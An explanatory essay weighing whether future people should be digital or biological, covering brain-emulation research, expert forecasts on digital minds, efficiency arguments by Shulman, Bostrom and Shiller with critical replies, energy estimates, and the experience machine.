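# Digital or biological: what form future people should take, and whether it matters for governing AI

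## What it would mean for a person to be digital

Every person so far has had a living brain in a living body. Some philosophers, computer scientists and entrepreneurs think that future people could exist as software running on computers, but they disagree about whether that would be good. Some hold that digital life would be better, because people living as software could avoid disease and ageing. Others hold that bodily life is better, or at least that nobody should trade it for a form of existence whose inner life nobody can check. A third group would leave the choice to each person. A fourth group accepts that most people might live as software but insists that someone must stay physically present to protect the machines everyone else depends on. The dispute bears on AI governance because some AI systems may themselves turn out to be persons, and because advanced AI may speed up the science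 that would let humans become software.

Writers use terms like "digital mind" and "digital person" loosely. In this report, a digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer and has welfare, meaning that its life can go well or badly for it. It need not resemble a human mind. A digital person is a digital mind with the psychology and standing of a person, while a biological person is a person whose mind is a living brain in a living body. A mind's substrate is the physical material that carries it, such as neurons or silicon chips. Substrate independence is the thesis that the same mental states can occur in different substrates if the right processes run in them. A digital person's host is whoever physically controls the computer on which that person runs.

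### Digital is not the same as virtual

The word "digital" conflates two questions: whether anyone could copy a person's mind exactly, and whether that person acts in the material world or a simulated one.

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) explained what exact copying depends on. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped found modern neural-network research, was lecturing at the University of Toronto about AI, but the point also applies to people. A digital computer stores everything as discrete symbols and is built so precisely that any two machines do the same thing with the same symbols. This takes a lot of energy and careful manufacturing, but it lets the software be separated from the hardware. Hinton calls an AI model that runs this way "immortal" because it can run on another machine if the first is destroyed.

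The alternative to a digital system is an analogue one that learns to exploit the quirks of its own hardware. It can run on very little power, but what it learns works only on that hardware and is lost when the hardware fails, so Hinton calls the computation "mortal". At best, a younger machine can learn to imitate the older one's outputs, a slow process that he compares to education. Digital models can share what they learn much faster, because thousands of copies can train on different data and then average the changes in their connection strengths.

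A brain is on the mortal side of this divide. Even if a surgeon could read the strength of every synapse (a junction between two neurons) in one brain, those numbers would not work in another brain with different neurons. Exact copying requires a complete description that any suitable machine will execute in the same way. Brains don't have one, but digital people would, so someone could back them up, duplicate them, or rewind them, which means restoring them to an earlier saved state and running them again, perhaps with different inputs.

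The model is "immortal" only in the sense that it can outlast any one machine. Somebody must still keep the file and choose to run it. A human who became software would be converted from analogue to digital once, by a scan that approximates the brain. Every later copy of the software could be exact, but it would still only approximate the original human.

A person with either an analogue or a digital mind could conceivably have either a physical or a virtual body. An ordinary human has an analogue mind and a physical body. The heroes of the film *The Matrix* spend much of their lives with analogue minds and virtual bodies, since their living brains receive signals from a simulated world. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, a companion to a series of essays on the long-run future, describes the two digital cases. In one, a digital person sits at a simulated desk in a simulated office and answers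 real emails. In the other, a digital person's mind receives input from cameras and microphones and sends commands to a robot.

Physical presence is the ability to act on and guard matter directly. It can come from a biological body, a robot body or control of one's own hardware. A digital person in a robot can handle nearby objects, but if the mind runs in a data centre a thousand miles away, the host can still switch it off, and the robot body is no help unless it can reach the building. The office worker has no body but can hire people to do physical work.

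### Which people, and better for whom

Digital people could come about in three ways. An emulation, or upload, is made by scanning a particular human's brain and running a model of it. It would begin with that human's memories and, presumably, their beliefs about what they own. A digital descendant has digital parents. The Cold Takes FAQ gives the hypothetical example of a digital couple who create a child whose mind is a hybrid of their own. A person-like AI is one that engineers build without a human template, probably by machine learning, and that has the psychology and standing of a person whether or not they meant it to.

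An argument that works for one of these kinds of digital person may fail for another. The worry that the original person dies in the transfer applies only to emulations, because a digital descendant was never transferred. All of them are open to the worry that computers cannot feel, though it applies less strongly to an emulation, which at least reproduces the organisation of a brain that did feel.

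"Future people" is also ambiguous. It can mean people alive now who might switch, who can consent and who have bodies and attachments to lose. It can also mean people who do not exist yet, whose form parents, companies or governments will choose. Nobody can ask for their consent, and it is unclear whether the choice could harm or benefit them. If a couple chooses between having a biological child and a digital one, these would be two different children. The digital child could not complain that she would have been better off biological, because she would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. "Better for that person" has a fairly clear meaning for someone who switches, since we can compare two ways their life might continue (assuming they survive the transfer), but a shaky one for someone not yet created.

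"Better" can also mean better for the world, or better for people already alive. Suppose a company fills a data centre with a million contented digital people. Their lives may be good for them, and anyone who thinks that more good lives make a better world will say that the world has improved. But people already alive may be worse off. Cold Takes forecasts that digital people would become the dominant political and military players through their numbers and speed, and would probably determine what life was like for biological humans. So someone can think that digital life is good for those who live it and good for the world, and still oppose it for the sake of people alive now.

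### How someone would make an emulation

A computer program can behave like a person without being an emulation of one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation as one that matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. By this standard, even a convincing chatbot trained on a dead relative's messages is not an upload.

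Making an emulation would take five steps: preserve the brain, scan it, trace its wiring, model its cells and run the model.

Preservation comes first because present methods of mapping a brain in full detail destroy it. Chemicals fix the tissue in place after death. For long storage, researchers have combined this with deep cooling, in a technique called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation. A 2015 study used it to preserve the neural structure of rabbit and pig brains in fine detail, according to Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?*, and the team won a prize in 2018 for preserving the brain of a large mammal. Nobody can restart such a brain. The hope is that its structure holds enough information for a later reconstruction, but opinion is divided. In a survey described in Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*, more than 300 American physicians gave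 a median probability of 25.5 per cent that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information. Physicians have no special knowledge of how brains store memories, so their estimate is more an opinion than a finding.

Researchers can scan very small brains, but the process is slow. To map the nervous system of a male fruit fly, a team that published in September 2026 cut it into 66 pieces, then repeatedly imaged the surface of each piece and shaved off a very thin layer. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that seven electron microscopes ran for a year to image tissue the size of a poppy seed. The resulting map covers 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. For the human brain, researchers have reconstructed a cubic millimetre of cortex with about 57,000 cells. Diario Las Américas' *Podremos copiar tu cerebro* puts the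 data for it at 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer to swell the tissue to as much as twenty times its size. Ordinary light microscopes can then image it, and dyes can mark proteins that don't show up in an electron microscope's grey images.

Tracing means following each neuron through the stack of images. Software does most of it, but it breaks some neurons into fragments and fuses others, so people must find the mistakes. A proofreader takes 20 to 30 minutes on a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or longer on a mouse neuron, which has many more branches.

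That labour made mapping mammal brains look hopeless until recently. In 2023 the research charity Wellcome published *Scaling connectomics*, a plan for mapping the whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and the work could take up to 17 years. In January 2026 Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, wrote in *Building Brains on a Computer* that he sees a path to the same map for about $100 million in about five years. He credits expansion microscopy and two methods that reduce human proofreading. E11 Bio (2024), a research nonprofit, had identified proofreading as the one major cost bottleneck. Its own method gives each neuron a combination of proteins that works as a coloured barcode, so that software can tell neighbouring neurons apart. The other is PATHFINDER, a Google Research tool that learned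 from thousands of verified neurons what a plausible one looks like. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about eightyfold.

The new figure deserves some suspicion. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 gives roughly $90–260 million, excluding imaging. Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each later one tens of millions, assuming that software will by then do nearly all the proofreading. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, and a programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028. Still, even the higher of Schons's two estimates is a small fraction of Wellcome's. He extrapolates that a first human map, with more than a thousand times as many neurons, would cost about $100 billion.

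Researchers know least about modelling. A wiring map shows how neurons are connected but not how each cell responds to its inputs, which researchers normally learn by recording living neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues find that no method has yet captured individual spikes from 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, cover about half of them for a few minutes. Complete recording of a mammal's brain will not be possible for the foreseeable future, so modellers would have to infer a neuron's function from its structure and molecules, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Researchers also don't know which details a model must include. Hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the rules by which connections change with experience may all be necessary.

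This gap affects who could become digital. Because researchers will have to pool data from many brains, Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality. Such an emulation would be a new person whose form others chose, so it would not help anyone now alive who hopes to become digital.

A lack of data is a bigger obstacle to running the model than a lack of computing power. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, for about five minutes of biological time. But they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fraction of its real connections. The simulation showed that a supercomputer can handle that many neurons, but it could not show that the result worked like a brain.

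Schons's optimistic timetable has a convincing emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. Much depends on how far AI can speed up the work. The Cold Takes FAQ says that neuroscience alone seems nowhere near uploading, but that uploading might be possible in the next few decades if advanced AI speeds up research in general. Schons expects large gains at some steps but doubts that they will multiply across the whole process, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows.

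### The fly that Eon Systems ran

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems claimed to have completed this chain for a fruit fly. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced a simulated fly with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) and called it a real uploaded animal. He admitted that the fly could not form long-term memories, but he did not explain how Eon had measured the 91 per cent. The technical account that the company published two days later does not include the figure.

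That account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. When something happens in the simulated world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in a brain model. The model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and follows the wiring of a real fly's brain. Activity spreads through it for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a small set of neurons that carry commands from brain to body and translates their activity into instructions to turn, walk or groom. A simulated body carries out the instruction, its sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats.

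The brain model selected behaviours and the body model performed them. The body came with controllers already trained to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect, for example, turning speed. They also describe the visual system's activity, which is striking in the video, as "somewhat decorative", since it hardly influenced what the fly did. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from later that month, argues that the video would look much the same if the brain were replaced with a script that made the fly groom when there was dust, feed when there was sugar and otherwise walk.

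Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point by experiment. Her team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and got the body to walk by using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to train a network that translated the worm signals into leg movements. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other neuroscientists who suspect that a random network would do as well. The parallel with Eon is imperfect because Eon reports that it set its translation by hand, but in both cases a convincing walk on screen is no evidence that the brain model is right. Carboncopies, a foundation that works on brain emulation, wants the model's internal activity tested against that of living flies. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report, told The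 Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy".

Eon did connect a wiring-based model of a whole fly brain to a simulated body, so that each affected the other. Shiu's 2024 brain model had already provided good evidence that wiring alone can predict some feeding and grooming circuits. Eon's model had no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, but two teams then published maps of the brain and cord together in 2026. The team from Harvard and Princeton found that local circuits near the body parts involved control many of the fly's behaviours, as Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’* reports. If human bodies work partly the same way, scanning only the head may not be enough.

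### What experts expect

Forecasters are more confident about digital minds than the state of emulation would suggest, mainly because emulation is only one way to make them. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to count only those whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a human.

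Participants gave a median probability of 90 per cent that digital minds are possible in principle, and 73 per cent that anyone will ever create one. The median probability that someone will have done so was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. The later figures are probably lower because many participants allowed for a catastrophe that would end the effort first.

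Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The breakdown by group partly supports this. For 2040, researchers on digital minds gave a median probability of 50.5 per cent and professional forecasters gave 15 per cent, though seven forecasters are too few for a firm conclusion. However, AI researchers and members of the American public in a larger survey, which Caviola and Saad cite, also gave even odds of AI systems with subjective experience by 2050.

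The survey's numbers are something like upper bounds for digital persons, not forecasts, because a system could feel pleasure and pain as intensely as a human and still lack the psychology of a person. For emulations, the bounds are looser still. Participants judged brain simulations the most likely kind of system to support experience in principle, but expected machine-learning systems to do so first. If that order holds for persons too, engineers will have chosen the form of the first digital people before any living human has the option of becoming digital.

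## The case that future people should be digital

The arguments for digital life assume that digital persons would be conscious. If they were not, a data centre full of them would contain no more welfare than an empty one. Many people doubt this assumption, but we can grant it for now to see what else the case depends on. One argument is based on what a person would gain by living a digital life. Another is impartial, and is based on which kind of people would get the most well-being out of the world's resources.

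### What digital life offers the person who lives it

Holden Karnofsky describes the attractions of being digital in his Cold Takes essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. A biological person with cancer suffers even if everyone would prefer otherwise. A digital person would fall ill only if the software made them ill, so they could live without disease, hunger, ageing or disabling pain. They would need little besides computing power. The designers of a virtual world could even make assault impossible by blocking any signal corresponding to a punch or gunshot from reaching another person's mind.

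Control over their environment would also let digital people have experiences that humans can't. They could inhabit someone else's body, visit outer space, or eat anything without worrying about their health. The same control would give a hostile host almost unlimited power over them. Digital people might also think thousands or even millions of times faster than humans. They could live anywhere a computer can run, so they could settle other planets much more easily than people who need air and food.

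Backups would protect digital people against accidents, since someone whose machine failed would lose only the time since the last save. Copies would also let people try things out. Karnofsky imagines someone who wonders whether to take up meditation and makes a copy who meditates for several years, perhaps at high speed. If the copy likes the results, the original can follow. The copy would have to be willing, and Karnofsky suggests that it might share the original's curiosity, agree in exchange for a pleasant retirement, or think of the two of them as the same person.

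Biological people may get some of these benefits too. The Cold Takes FAQ predicts that if digital and biological people stay on good terms, biological people will get nearly unlimited medicine, including a cure for ageing. Health would then be a weak reason to prefer digital life, and the case for it would rest more on speed, copying and control of the environment. Karnofsky thinks a digital future could be very good or very bad, and that how it starts could determine which.

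In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine digital lives "bubbling over with happiness", with superhuman understanding and freedom from pain and disease. They are mainly describing minds that engineers design from scratch, but they add, citing the philosopher David Chalmers among others, that uploaded humans might share at least some of these benefits.

### More well-being from the same resources

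Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom focus mainly on efficiency. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains so much more from any sacrifice than its victims lose that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build something similar, which they call a super-beneficiary, a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human does. They describe nine ways to make one and argue that, with so many, at least one will probably work.

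Anyone with spare hardware could reproduce a digital mind almost at once by copying it. If the copies earned enough to pay for more hardware, their numbers could grow exponentially and drive down wages. But companies might routinely erase older minds to free up hardware for the latest version, so enormous numbers of people would die young when they could have lived for centuries.

However, numbers alone don't make anyone a super-beneficiary. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary from Arb Research, argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse what digital minds would achieve collectively with how efficient each one would be. If a digital person used as many resources as a human and was equally happy, a thousand of them would have a thousand times the well-being of one human but would also use a thousand times the resources. Moving resources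 from the human to them would not increase total well-being. The argument works only if digital lives require fewer resources than human lives or are better.

Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be cheaper to support than humans. Hardware prices have fallen for decades, a virtual house costs less than a real one, and a digital mind doesn't suffer from bad weather or pollution. In their hypothetical, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They say this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds in a shortage.

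Running digital people faster does not make them more efficient if hardware costs rise in proportion to speed. If a digital person at ordinary speed uses one unit of hardware, ten units can run one person at ten times that speed or ten people at ordinary speed. Either way, the result is ten years of experience per calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson for the view that cost would rise almost in proportion to speed until well past human speed, and more steeply after that. Speeding people up beyond that point would yield less experience for the same money.

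Being able to run faster would give digital people a good use for extra money. A rich digital person could buy hundreds of years of life within one calendar year, while a human billionaire gets only one, however much they spend. That benefit would go to someone who already exists, which matters to anyone who doubts that creating happy people is a benefit.

Digital minds might also feel better than humans do, a possibility Shulman and Bostrom call hedonic skew. Evolution limits human pleasure. We stop enjoying food once we are full, and boredom dulls most things we repeat. An engineer could relax these limits in a new mind more easily than a doctor could in a living brain, where large changes might also destroy the patient's identity. The Arb commentary replies that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it and stop functioning.

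A more speculative idea is that digital minds could feel pleasures more intense than any human can. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal does nearly as much good. So evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. An engineer could correct the imbalance, but could also create worse pain. The commentary expresses doubt that the maximum intensity of pleasure can differ between minds, because it is so hard to say what would make one person's pleasure more intense than another's. In a comment below it, a reader suggests copying a human brain digitally, then changing it in small steps, each of which makes the same experience more intense. This might show that one mind feels more than another, but perhaps not how much more.

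Some philosophers think well-being consists in getting what one wants. On that view, a designer could easily create well-being by building minds with preferences that take very little to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that a theory can exclude unreasonable preferences, and reply that virtual reality could satisfy ordinary ones for love, knowledge and achievement with few resources. The fourteen-star example seems to me to count more against this theory of well-being than in favor of building such minds.

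Building minds with stronger preferences is harder to make sense of. Economists represent preferences by giving each outcome a number, and multiplying all of one person's numbers by a thousand changes none of their choices. The numbers therefore can't show that one mind wants something more than another does. Some methods for comparing people give everyone's preferences equal weight, which mostly rules out super-beneficiaries of this kind. But these methods may also give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person.

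Others hold that some things are good for us whether or not we enjoy or want them, such as knowledge, friendship and moral virtue. A digital mind could have more of each. It could keep up more friendships for longer, or pursue an elaborate project for centuries without losing interest. The commentary raises the concern that a mind built to excel at one of these goods might end up with little of the others, and a good life may need a balance.

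The last route is size, and it raises a problem for anyone who wants future *people* to be digital. The most efficient choice is a vast number of tiny minds if well-being rises more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, and a few giant minds if it rises faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size were the human one. The impartial argument may therefore favour something like digital insects, or a single enormous mind, over a society of digital persons, so someone who wants the future to contain persons needs a further reason for that.

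Shulman and Bostrom don't conclude that humans should give way. They compare three worlds: one gives everything to humans, one gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and one gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. By utilitarian standards, the third is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that it may also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because a digital economy would be much richer than today's. The commentary objects that they never explain the 90 per cent. They presumably mean that extra wealth does little for people who are already very rich, which is plausible, but the figure is a guess.

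### How much power a digital person would use

Much of the argument depends on the claim that digital life would be cheaper. The Arb commentary points out that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence for this claim, but it can be roughly checked.

A human who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 100 watts, of which the brain uses about 20. Including heating, transport, factories and everything else, humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts, or about 2.5 kilowatts per person. For the hypothetical to hold, a digital mind would have to run on a 120th of what a human uses. That is less than one watt if we count only food, and about 21 watts if we count all energy use. Even the higher figure is only about what a human brain uses.

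Nobody knows how much computing a mind needs. The usual starting point is a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) explains that he based his estimates on four things: the number of neurons and what each might compute, the difficulty of tasks that particular brain regions perform, the brain's energy use and the minimum energy physically needed to erase information, and the amount of communication inside the brain. His best guess was 10¹⁵ operations a second. The Cold Takes FAQ gives his high-end estimate as 10²², ten million times more. It puts the price of a machine that can do 10¹⁴ operations a second at about $10,000, and one that can do 10²² at about $1 trillion.

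Newer papers haven't narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, but only as a convention, and warns that a computer that fast might not reproduce a human mind.

The warning matters because Carlsmith's best guess is of the computing needed to match what a brain can do. An emulation must also reproduce how the brain does it, which could take far more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports on a 2008 study of emulation by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. The three levels of detail that their workshop participants found most plausible needed 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations a second. According to Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), simulating a millisecond of activity in one piece of a neuron takes about 1,200 operations with a standard model of its electrical currents, but 13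 with a simplified one. It isn't clear whether the simplified model leaves out anything that matters.

The remaining figure is energy per operation. A graphics card that Sandberg cites used about 40 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). He also cites Koomey's law, the observation that the energy needed per operation halves about every 1.57 years. Ten more years at that pace would give roughly half a picojoule in 2026, close to what chipmakers now advertise for low-precision arithmetic at full load. The table uses a rounder and slightly more conservative figure of one picojoule, which excludes cooling and assumes that low precision is enough for an emulation.

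| Operations per second | Source of the figure | Power needed | Equivalent in average people's total energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's best guess for matching a brain's abilities | 1 kilowatt | less than half a person |
| 10¹⁶ | Convention in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10 kilowatts | 4 people |
| 10¹⁸ | Emulation, least detailed of the three levels | 1 megawatt | 400 people |
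| 10²² | Emulation, middle level; also Carlsmith's high end | 10 gigawatts | 4 million people |
| 10²⁵ | Emulation, most detailed level | 10 terawatts | 4 billion people |

In the top row, the energy that one average person uses could already run two and a half digital people. Running 120 would take chips about 50 times more efficient, which are less than a decade away if Koomey's law keeps holding. In every other row, a digital person today would use more energy than a human.

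Better chips can't keep reducing the energy needed for the lower rows indefinitely. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit, which depends on temperature. Sandberg calculates that at body temperature, 20 watts is enough for only around 10²² erasures a second. An ordinary computer erases many bits in each arithmetical operation, so it could not run an emulation that needs 10²² operations a second on as little power as a brain uses. Very cold computers, or reversible ones that avoid erasing information, might get round this, but they have drawbacks of their own.

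A person-like AI might need far fewer resources than an emulation. Sandberg points out that a computer can add a list of a thousand numbers in microseconds, while a human needs about an hour because the human is using a brain that evolved for other purposes. A designer who didn't have to copy neurons could leave a lot out. The efficiency argument is therefore strongest for future people whom engineers would design from scratch, and weakest for living humans who want to be uploaded in full detail.

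### Shiller's argument for replacing humanity

Shulman and Bostrom would leave humans a share, but Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues from four premises that humanity should arrange its own extinction to make room for something better.

The first is that engineers will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love. Shiller admits that he cannot properly defend the claim about consciousness. The second is that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our defects. Humans age, fall ill, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly because evolution selected for survival rather than happiness.

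The third premise is the moral claim that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if our choice changes who those generations will be. Shiller defends it by comparing it to a principle most people already accept, that we shouldn't heat the planet for our own modest gain, even though the people who suffer will owe their existence to that decision. If it is wrong to make the future worse in this way, he suggests, it shouldn't be optional to make it better. Because of the non-identity problem, neither choice harms or helps any particular future person, so we can't treat the two cases differently on the grounds that harming is worse than failing to help. In both, we are choosing between a future with more well-being and one with less. He adds that nearly every large policy has some bad effects on the distant future, so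 a morality that counted only the harms would forbid almost everything.

The fourth premise is that land, energy and materials are finite and that artificial people would make better use of them. Shiller concludes that once we can build artificial people with much better lives, we should make them instead of new humans. He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would die out because people had artificial children or because each generation was smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls this the "good and decent" thing for our species to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty.

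Shiller answers several objections. One is that struggle and imperfection make life worthwhile. He replies that designers can include them, and that it would be remarkable if evolution had given us the ideal amount. Another is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He argues that medicine would have to work with bodies that nobody designed for easy repair, and that humans would still need food and space. A third is that human beings add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial people could differ from each other much more than humans do, and that a small human community could survive to preserve variety. He also invites anyone who finds the conclusion absurd to treat the argument as a disproof of one of its premises, and to say which one.

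### Replies on behalf of the living

One option is to reject the moral premise, as person-affecting views do. These views start from the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. A digital person who is never created misses out on nothing, so on this view nobody has a duty to create her, and there is a duty not to if creating her would harm existing people. Shulman and Bostrom object that the strict version also removes our reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

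The Arb Research commentary replies that this objection conflates two views. Someone can think that adding happy people to the world is neutral and still accept that some acts are good without being better for any particular person. That is correct, but I doubt it helps much against Shiller. If there will be a next generation anyway, whatever explains why we should prefer a well-off generation on a cool planet to a different, worse-off one on a hot planet also seems to favour a well-off digital generation over a worse-off human one. Neutrality about extra people defeats the argument for filling the galaxy with digital minds, but not the argument for replacing our own children with them. Defeating that argument requires the strict view that an act can be good only if it is better for some particular person, and this view has trouble explaining why we should prefer the generation on the cool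 planet.

The requirement that we sacrifice little is easier to attack. Many people want human grandchildren and the continuation of their languages and traditions. Shiller treats this attachment as a bias like racism, but frustrating it would still be a sacrifice for the people who have it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom Shulman and Bostrom discuss, adds that beings with a greater capacity for well-being would have a dominant claim on scarce resources once they existed, so humans have reason not to create them. John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that having artificial successors could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. This is a reason to have artificial children, but not to stop having human ones.

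Shiller's premise about resources, like Shulman and Bostrom's, has to hold for each individual. Being able to make billions of digital people doesn't help his argument unless each would do better than a human with the same resources. They might if each needed 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 10¹⁸, on present hardware, each would use as much energy as 400 people, and replacing humanity with emulations would waste the resources Shiller wants to save. Even if digital people came to need very few resources, human extinction would gain little. If humans could thrive on 0.01 per cent of a rich future's resources, their extinction would free up only that 0.01 per cent.

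Efficiency also gives a living person no reason to become digital. Suppose a woman of fifty is deciding whether to upload, and somebody tells her that the energy she uses could support 120 digital strangers. That might be a reason to use less energy or give money away, but it doesn't show that her own life would go better as software. She would care about lower living costs if she paid her own bills, and about an end to arthritis or the chance of another thousand years. These are the benefits on Karnofsky's list, and she gets them only if she survives the transfer.

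## The case for keeping a biological body

Someone can accept that digital persons would be conscious and still think people should stay biological. The practical part of the case is that medicine might give living people most of what they hope to get from uploading. The rest is about what makes a life good. It draws on arguments about illusion, dependence and death from philosophers who mostly weren't thinking about uploads, so these need some adjusting to apply to them.

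### Repairing the body instead

The fifty-year-old woman considering uploading might want an end to arthritis and the chance to live another thousand years. In principle, she could have both without becoming software. Aubrey de Grey, who popularised this idea in *Ending Aging* (2007), thinks of ageing as a build-up of damage, such as lost cells, mutations and waste that cells can't break down. Doctors could repair this damage every so often, as mechanics do with vintage cars, instead of having to prevent it. The first treatments would only need to keep patients alive until better ones arrived.

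A rejuvenated person could still die in an accident or a pandemic, but probably not for a long time. If her chance of dying stayed at one in a thousand each year, roughly the figure for a young American adult today, she would live another thousand years on average and have a 37 per cent chance of living at least that long. A digital person with good backups might live even longer.

Rejuvenation looks safer than uploading mainly because a doctor can try a treatment on one joint, watch the patient and stop if she gets worse. Uploading her with present scanning methods would destroy her brain, so she couldn't go back if the emulation turned out to have missing memories or chronic pain. Nicholas Agar adds the risk that an upload would not be conscious at all, but rejuvenation looks safer even without that risk.

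Neither thousand-year biological lives nor brain emulations exist yet. In 2009 three American laboratories reported that the drug rapamycin extended the lives of mice that started taking it at 600 days old, about sixty in human terms. In 2020 a Harvard-led team restored some sight to old mice by partly resetting the pattern of active genes in their eye cells. These results fall far short of thousand-year lives, and treatments that work in mice often fail in humans. But even partial success in slowing aging could give people ten extra healthy years, while a partial emulation would be worth nothing to the person whose brain was scanned.

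None of this helps a couple deciding whether to have a biological child or a digital one. A digital child would never go through a scan, and she would start life with the backups and speed that rejuvenation can't provide. Her parents would have to believe that biological life contains something digital life lacks to think it better for her generation.

### The experience machine

One possible reason to keep a biological body is contact with reality. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. The customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She doesn't know she is there, and believes she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose experiences for the next two. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, for three reasons. We want to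 do things, not just feel as if we are doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Most philosophers would refuse too. In a 2020 survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), about 1,640 philosophers answered this question; 76.9 per cent said or leaned towards saying that they would not enter the machine, and 13.3 per cent that they would.

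But some of this reluctance may have little to do with reality. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked American students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in the machine by mistake and could now leave. When he told them that their real selves were in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent stayed. Even when he told them they would wake up as rich artists in Monaco, half stayed. De Brigard suggested that people tend to prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias.

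Later experiments support the same conclusion. Dan Weijers found in 2014 that 84 per cent of his participants refused Nozick's original offer, but they split almost evenly when choosing for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that 29 per cent of people would plug in, but 53 per cent would take a pill with similar effects, so the tank and electrodes probably put some people off.

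Status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, though. In the version where De Brigard told students nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose to give up a life they knew for one they knew nothing about. Presumably many of them cared whether their lives were real. The experiments suggest that this concern is common, but weaker than the usual refusals imply.

Even if we fully accept the concern, it is about how a person lives, not whether she is digital. The customer in Nozick's experience machine has a living brain in a living body. Her life seems bad because she is alone, deceived about where she is and following a script, so that she can't fail and nobody benefits from what she does. A digital person need not live like that. Thousands of digital people could share one world, know that it was virtual, and spend years on projects that might fail. They could also affect people outside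 that world. For example, a biological patient's survival could depend on a digital surgeon operating through a robot.

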